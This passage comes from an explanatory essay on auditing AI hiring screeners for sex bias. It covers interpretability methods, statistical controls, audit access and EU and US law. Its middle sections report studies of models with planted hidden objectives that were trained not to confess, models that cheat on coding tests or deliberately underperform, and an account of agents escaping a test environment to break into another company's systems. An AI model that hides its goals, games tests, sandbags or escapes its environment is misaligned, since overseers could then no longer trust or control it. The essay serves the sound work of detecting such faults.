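Méloux and colleagues would go further and treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would specify the question, the kinds of explanation they will consider and the measure of error, then report the uncertainty and list every explanation that fits equally well. For example, the screener that stores "woman" twice applies the penalty if either copy is present. An auditor who disables one copy at a time still sees the penalty each time, which leaves three explanations that fit: the first copy, the second, or both. Inserting the first copy into a man's run produces the penalty, which rules out the second copy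 as the only one that matters. Inserting the second copy rules out the first as the only one.

This works in a toy example because we know where the copies are. The researchers acknowledge that in a large network, nobody knows in advance which edits will tell the explanations apart. They also answer the possible objection that better methods will solve these problems without new statistics, pointing out that most of the fixes so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers adopted one at a time. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. An auditor could therefore look for leads in J-lens words or autoencoder features without a blank control, and would need one only for claims in the audit report.

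### Features and labels that change between runs

Even a feature that passes these tests may exist only in one autoencoder. Training starts from random numbers, and changing the seed that generates them produces a different set of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same activations from GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and changed only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. Many features reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

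The features that disappeared tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters or fragments of words, and deleting them damaged the model's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. As a group, they still covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. The information in that region is therefore reproducible, although each autoencoder divides it up differently.

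Large autoencoders are less stable than small ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared pairs of autoencoders trained for Google's Gemini with different seeds. With 512 features, 92 per cent had a match in the other autoencoder, but with 32,768 only 55 per cent did. An auditor may still need a large autoencoder, because a small one may have no feature for something as specific as recent immigration. An auditor who finds an "immigrant" feature in a large autoencoder should train a second one with another seed and look for a match. If there is none, the auditor can test the group of related features together, but shouldn't present the single feature as a unit of the model's own computation.

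The labels that language models write for features also vary. A second model usually scores each label by using it to predict where else the feature is active. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random selection of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices caused more variation in the scores than the autoencoder's design did, on all four scoring methods and both models they tested.

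The random selection of examples had an especially large effect. For three of the four methods, the ten highest-scoring features from one selection overlapped with the ten from another about as often as they would by chance. Average scores hardly changed, so looking only at averages would have hidden this. Rewording the labels had little effect on most methods. An auditor who picks features because their labels score well should therefore draw new example texts and check whether the same features still score highest. These researchers measured only the consistency of the scores, and a wrong label could still score consistently well.

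A label can also fit every example the auditor has tried and still be wrong in a way that changes the verdict on bias. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine "el". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man a doctor, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. If the neuron represents "doctor", the model is choosing gender by profession, which is a bias, whereas if it represents "male", the model is only expressing a gender it has already assigned. Only sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors, such as a male nurse, can show which label is right. In a hiring audit, a feature that is active on career breaks might equally be a feature for women if nearly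 all the career breaks in the sample are women's. To tell which it is, the auditor needs résumés from men with career breaks and women without them.

### Finding a bias that someone has planted

A method that never reports anything would pass every blank control, so an auditor also needs to know that the method can find a bias when there is one. Vohra and Ravikiran tested their statistics by planting gaps in the outputs they analysed. To test whether auditors can find a bias in a model's internals, researchers can plant one in the model itself. They call a model with a deliberately trained fault a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

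In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues made this kind of test into a game. Their model, like the one in the test of natural language autoencoders, secretly catered to its graders' supposed prejudices, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The graders were reward models, programs that companies use to train chatbots. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found the hidden objective. In another game in 2025, auditors who could only question the models could not identify the ones that deliberately did badly in tests.

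*Verbalizable Representations* applies the J-lens to the chocolate-loving model. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were often among the lens's top 25 words, even for a prompt as unrelated as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the planted objective, and the older logit lens found neither in the biased model. The comparison model is a proper control, but the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from words such as "assistant" and "chat" at many layers.

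The lens may also be better suited to this bias than to one in hiring. Marks and colleagues had taught the model about the graders' prejudices, so it had knowledge it could put into words, whereas a screening model could learn to score women lower without any such knowledge. In a second model, which had learned to cheat on coding tests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared only when the prompt was about code. An auditor of a hiring model should therefore use the firm's own prompts.

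A commenter on an internet forum reported a test that was less favourable to the lens, using a published J-lens for the open model Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the model had silently followed a hint. The detector scored 0.746 on new data, against 0.690 for a classifier that only counted words, a smaller gap than the commenter had required in advance. In a blank control, the lens scored 0.591 (interval 0.532 to 0.659). The commenter calls this chance, but if 0.5 is guessing on this scale, the interval lies slightly above it. This is one informal test on one small model, but few others compare the lens with word counts.

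### Internal tools against plain questioning

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator instead. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions of each kind, and trained the resulting 56 models not to confess. The investigator could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

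| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues a raw text, from openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, from prompts written by a helper model | 53.2% |
| The model continues a reply that a helper model has begun | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the internals. Internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on the models with the strongest training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little help overall, though they helped with a model that was subtly hostile to AI regulation. The investigator found this hostility in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the best questioning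 tools.

None of the 14 behaviours is a demographic bias. The closest is giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the investigator find this. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. By following up on this, the investigator found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. An auditor with access to a screener's raw text interface could try something similar by having the screener write résumés or interview notes and looking for patterns in who gets hired.

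Part of the problem was that the investigator sometimes didn't follow up good clues from the tools. Models steered towards honesty also often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions differently when the patient was a woman, young or Asian. They kept 163 versions that showed their bias often when the trait was present and rarely when it wasn't. Another AI model, Gemma 4 31B, then questioned each version for up to 15 turns. It was told that the model answered medical questions and might be biased, but not how. The table gives the share of biased answers in which the model's written reasoning used the patient's trait.

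| Planted bias | Versions audited | Reasoning that used the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Lower doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis diagnosed in women | 59 | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | 9% |

The investigator found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily, the same order as how much the written reasoning revealed each bias. Adding a J-lens, an autoencoder or honesty steering helped with race. With age, where the investigator most needed help, honesty steering lowered its score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5.

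Two examples show how an internal tool can help or mislead the investigator. One version of the model gave a 35-year-old Asian man the lowest dose on offer. The J-lens listed "Asians", "ethnicity", "minimal" and "smaller", and the investigator identified underdosing, which it had missed without the lens. In a version with the age bias, honesty steering made the model mention lithium, a drug that didn't appear in the case. The investigator spent one whole attempt pursuing the idea that the model overprescribed lithium, and it never tested age.

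Internal tools could still be useful to a human auditor with more time. The investigators here were mid-sized AI models, and Gemma used only 3.4 of its 15 turns on average when it had no internal tools. But questioning takes little effort, and an auditor who tries it first will know what an internal method adds.

### How planted biases differ from learned ones

A planted race bias may be easier to find than one a model has learned from ordinary text. In Wang and colleagues' models, most of the reasoning behind the biased doses mentioned ethnicity, while in Karvonen and Marks' hiring test, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never cited race. Julian Minder and colleagues also showed in 2025 that retraining on a narrow set of examples leaves a compact, readable trace in the activations. A bias learned from billions of documents may be spread more thinly, as Ahsan and Wallace suspected of race in clinical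 notes.

If planted biases are easier to find than real ones, a method that struggles to find them is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Zhong and colleagues (2026) make this argument about their benchmark, *Pando*, which is simple but closer to automated decision-making than most. They trained small models to follow a hidden decision rule, such as when to buy a car given its attributes, and asked investigators to predict the models' decisions in new cases.

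But planting a bias can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to study. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the *Pando* models, which had been trained to answer only "yes" or "no". The models' reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original model's, and their general chat quality had fallen by about 14 per cent. The researchers retrained them with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The logit lens's ability to reveal the hidden rule then improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. The damage, rather than the lens, may therefore have caused some of the earlier failures.

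These are correlations, and they didn't all run the same way. Among the models with a planted race bias, those that kept more of their medical knowledge produced more J-lens words related to the bias. Among the models with a planted gender bias, those that kept more of their chat quality produced fewer. The training method matters in *AuditBench* too, where the average success rate was 51 per cent for the easiest kind of model and 22 per cent for the hardest. So no single figure from a planted test can serve as the detection rate for natural bias.

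An auditor can bring the test closer to the real case by planting biases in copies of the screener under audit. Wang and colleagues recommend moving the retrained weights part of the way back towards the original:

final weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × retrained weights

In one of their models, the planted bias stayed at full strength at q = 0.8. Moving back towards the original model restored much of the lost medical accuracy, but the bias fell below their threshold at q = 0.6 and lower.

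The auditor should make several copies that mark women down by different amounts, to learn the smallest penalty the method can detect. The auditor also needs clean copies, retrained on the same résumés with verdicts that ignore sex. *AuditBench* and the medical investigators examined only models with a planted fault, so their success rates don't show how often they would flag a clean one. A colleague who doesn't know which copies are biased should then apply the method to all of them. If the colleague flags none of 10 clean copies, the false-alarm rate could still be nearly 30 per cent. To show that it is below 5 per cent, the colleague would have to test about 60 clean copies and flag none.

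## Reporting the result and using it in law

If the auditor concludes that the bookkeeping firm's screener infers that some applicants are women and marks them down for it, the firm's managers, a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer will have to judge that conclusion without having seen the activations. The sentence "The model is biased against women" gives them nothing to check, and neither does "We found no bias inside the model."

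### What a finding should contain

Lee and colleagues argue that findings about a model's internals can serve as an evaluation only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. An auditor should therefore state which result would have overturned the finding, give enough detail for someone else to repeat the work, and use the finding to predict how the model will treat untested résumés. Lee and colleagues point out that editing a feature often changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. Different features can also seem to cause the same behaviour.

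The table is a short sample report on the bookkeeping firm's screener. All its numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| System | Open-weight model with 40 layers, which the firm retrained; version of 2 November 2026; the firm's own prompt; one-word answers |
| Definition of bias | The verdict or margin changes when only the name changes, from a man's to a woman's |
| Outside gap | 1,500 pairs; interviews for 44.1% of men's copies and 42.5% of women's; gap of 1.6 points (95% interval 0.6 to 2.6) |
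| Layer and position | Layer 20, last token; search on half the pairs, test on the other half |
| Claim | Used: the inferred sex lowers women's margins at its natural strength |
| Evidence that the model encodes sex | Probe accuracy of 96% on new names; at most 93% on 20 copies with random layers |
| Evidence that the model uses it | Swaps within pairs give a removal fraction of 0.60 and an installation fraction of 0.50 |
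| Controls | Removal fraction of at most 0.08 in 100 rounds with shuffled labels; the method flagged 8 of 10 copies with a planted penalty and 1 of 20 clean copies |
| Effect of removal | Gap of 0.4 points (−0.4 to 1.2); overall interview rate 43.0%, from 43.3% |
| Advance prediction | A women's sports team will lower the margin on résumés without names; on 300 new résumés it fell by 0.04 |
| What would have refuted the claim | A removal fraction no larger than the shuffled labels gave |
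| Not tested | Race, age, other prompts, outcomes for real applicants |

The swaps justify the word "used" in the claim, since the probe result alone would support only "encoded". To claim "latent", the auditor would also have to report which alteration brought out the penalty and how large that alteration was. For the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann, who want auditors to test internals as well as decisions, the report would have to state that the alteration was about 40 times the natural difference.

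The sample report also has weak points. The intervals for the gap before and after removal overlap, so those two figures alone don't prove that the edit shrank the gap. The auditor should use the same pairs to calculate an interval for the reduction itself. One false alarm in 20 clean copies is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 25 per cent.

### Who can run the internal tests

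Most entries in the table require the model's activations, which neither J. Moreno nor a firm that rents its model can normally get. The bookkeeping firm can run these tests because it has an open-weight model on its own computers. An outside auditor can run them only if the firm cooperates.

In 2024, Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only submit inputs and read outputs. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues recommended white-box access, which includes weights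 and activations, as well as access to documents and training data. They also wanted every audit report to state what access the auditor had.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also from 2024, puts more weight on black-box access. It treats this access as the minimum for any audit and notes that it works on any kind of model, carries less risk for the company, and shows how the system actually behaves. Later evidence partly supports this view, since the best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests with planted faults needed no access to internals.

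In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers with known gaps between two groups, then trained auditing networks to estimate the gaps. Submitting more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A gap is a difference between average outputs, so the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate it. An auditor who wants to measure a hiring gap more precisely should therefore ask to submit more queries before asking for the weights.

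The second experiment tested whether an auditor could catch a dishonest developer who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With only yes-or-no answers, the auditor did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. Adding the model's raw score and internal layers raised the AUC by about 0.19 on average. These classifiers had only five inputs, and neither experiment tested whether an auditor can use internals to find out why a gap exists, which is the main reason to examine them in a hiring model.

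In practice, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports, outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely if ever receive access to internals or training data. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

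Companies have real reasons to refuse auditors access to a model's internals. Leaked weights would give away the product, and activations from real applications contain personal data. Even ordinary access lets outsiders imitate a model or extract some of its training data. Casper and colleagues recommend letting auditors run analyses on a model without being able to copy it, for example through a restricted interface or in a secure room, with legal penalties for leaks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, the highest being white-box access. It suggests white-box access for models whose capabilities jump sharply, or when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

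An auditor could examine a hiring model without the weights leaving the firm. The auditor would send the firm a program and a set of résumés, and the firm would return each résumé's margin and its value along the gender direction. The firm could cheat by running the program on a less biased model, but it would have to keep up the pretence across many layers and résumés, which is harder than changing a few verdicts.

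### Explanations under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Scholars have disagreed about whether this is a right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) recounts. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025).

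A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her showed very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow it. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The court added that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

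An employer could meet that last standard without looking inside its model. It could rerun J. Moreno's résumé with changed details and tell her, for example, that eight years of ledger work instead of six would have got her an interview. But an employer that only forwarded the model's written reasons might not be describing what the system "actually applied", as in Todd Baker's case.

Internal evidence would be most useful in a dispute about what the system did. Dun & Bradstreet claimed that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company making such a claim must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. A regulator could therefore examine evidence that an applicant never sees.

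The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely on especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin and health but not sex, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law serving a substantial public interest allows it. In 2022 the CJEU ruled that data revealing such a trait indirectly can count as sensitive too. If an auditor showed that a lender's model inferred ethnicity from names and used it to refuse loans, the finding could be evidence of a breach. Whether a pattern in a model's activations counts as sensitive data is still an open question.

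These rights cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars doubt the right's effectiveness for this reason. The CJEU narrowed the gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The rule would still not cover decisions by a recruiter who seriously reconsiders each of the screener's recommendations.

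### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a decision isn't solely automated. *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions that seriously affect a person and that an organisation bases on output from a listed high-risk system, such as one for recruitment or credit scoring. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, expects the GDPR to overshadow it.

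The article doesn't mention the model's internals. A firm could probably satisfy it by stating that the model recommended rejection, that the recruiter followed the recommendation, and that missing experience was decisive. If the claim about experience came from the model's own account, only an outside or internal test of the model could show whether it was true.

The 2026 amendment to the Act did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postpones the duties for hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those duties are in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which keeps its original date. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, also shows the general starting date unchanged at 2 August 2026. On the face of the text, then, the right already applies.

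It is uncertain how much Article 86 will achieve before December 2027. The postponed part of the Act includes the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a firm could argue that no system is high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk systems, which already exists. The high-risk rules also won't apply to private firms' systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly.

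The amendment also lets companies use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. An auditor who wanted real applicants' ethnicity to train a probe would have to explain why invented matched pairs weren't enough. Another provision lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to their systems and appoint outside auditors. This power mainly covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. The bookkeeping firm, which adapted someone else's model, would normally answer to a national authority instead.

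### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European data protection law gives people much less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they supply. They proposed requiring companies to justify a sensitive or damaging inference in advance if it is hard to verify and will be used in an important decision. The company would have to show that the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the method is accurate and reliable. People could then challenge inferences they considered unreasonable.

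Suppose the screener infers that J. Moreno has small children. Even if the inference were correct, the firm would struggle to justify using it, since having children isn't relevant to keeping accounts. Correcting the inference wouldn't help her, because her complaint would be that the firm used it at all.

The proposal fits a company that sets out to calculate something specific, such as the probability that a customer is pregnant. It is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody at the bookkeeping firm decided to infer anything about children or would know that the model had done so. Without internal tests, the firm couldn't list the inferences it had to justify. But a model makes a huge number of inferences about each résumé, and a firm can't justify them all. A workable rule would probably have to cover only those that an auditor shows to affect decisions. The EU has not adopted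 the proposal, although the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* might help an applicant discover that an inference affected the decision.

### Treatment and impact in American law

American employment law forbids disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant worse because of sex or race. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual test of causation as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A matched pair does almost exactly this. Since 1991, a plaintiff has also been able to rely on showing that the protected trait was one motivating factor among others.

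Internal evidence could strengthen such a case by showing that the model inferred an applicant's sex and that the inference lowered her margin. But plaintiffs usually also have to show that the employer intended to discriminate, which a model's inference doesn't reveal. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed Derek Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday, which sells hiring software, but let his claims about unequal outcomes go ahead. After an internal audit, a firm that read the sample report and kept using the screener would find it hard to claim ignorance. Some firms may avoid commissioning such audits for that reason.

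Federal support for claims of disparate impact, which concern unequal outcomes, has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The order didn't repeal the employment statute, so rejected applicants can still sue. Some states have instead added protections. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group.

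A disparate-impact case starts from outcomes, so an applicant can begin one without evidence from inside the model, though such evidence can matter later. The plaintiff normally has to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, but a process whose parts can't be separated can count as one practice. If the employer proves that the practice is job-related, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. An edited screener that selected equally good bookkeepers with a smaller gap might be such an alternative. The edit would need legal care, because the 1991 law also forbids employers to adjust test scores on the basis of race or sex. Adding 0.4 to every woman's margin would clearly risk violating that ban. Moving everyone to the same midpoint is easier to defend, but it also changes results because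 of what the model inferred about sex.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an annual independent bias audit of automated tools that play a substantial part in hiring. The employer must publish a summary. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If real applicants had the same interview rates as the sample report, the ratio for women would be

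42.5 / 44.1 = 0.96

The city sets no pass mark, but under a common American rule of thumb a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this screener would look fine. The ratio doesn't show that some women lost an interview because of their names alone. Toy screener D, which favoured a club and never computed the group, gives the less favoured group a ratio of 20 / 80 = 0.25. Only outcomes matter under this law, so internal evidence is irrelevant to it.

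### When a report misleads

A firm could use a favorable report on its program's internal inferences to draw attention away from unequal outcomes. The maker of screener D could truthfully report that its program never infers the group, even though the groups' interview rates are far apart. A firm has more reason to do this when federal agencies pursue unequal treatment and neglect unequal outcomes, because it can present the report as an answer to the only question the agencies are asking. A regulator can guard against this by considering an internal finding only if it comes with interview rates for real applicants and evidence that the criteria behind any gap fit the job.

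Conversely, a report could raise alarm about an association that never affects anyone. A lender might then replace a fair model with a worse one, or erase information that the model needs. Such reports may be common, because attributes encoded in a model are easy to find.

The clean report seems to me more dangerous than the alarming one. The firm can answer an alarming report by running the matched pairs, and has every reason to. The people screener D rejects don't know about one another and can't run any test. But a false alarm is harmful too, especially if firms conclude from it that looking inside their models only creates legal trouble. So if an auditor finds an association but can't find an ordinary change to the prompt or training that makes it affect decisions, the auditor should list it as something to retest when the firm updates the model, and shouldn't call it discrimination.
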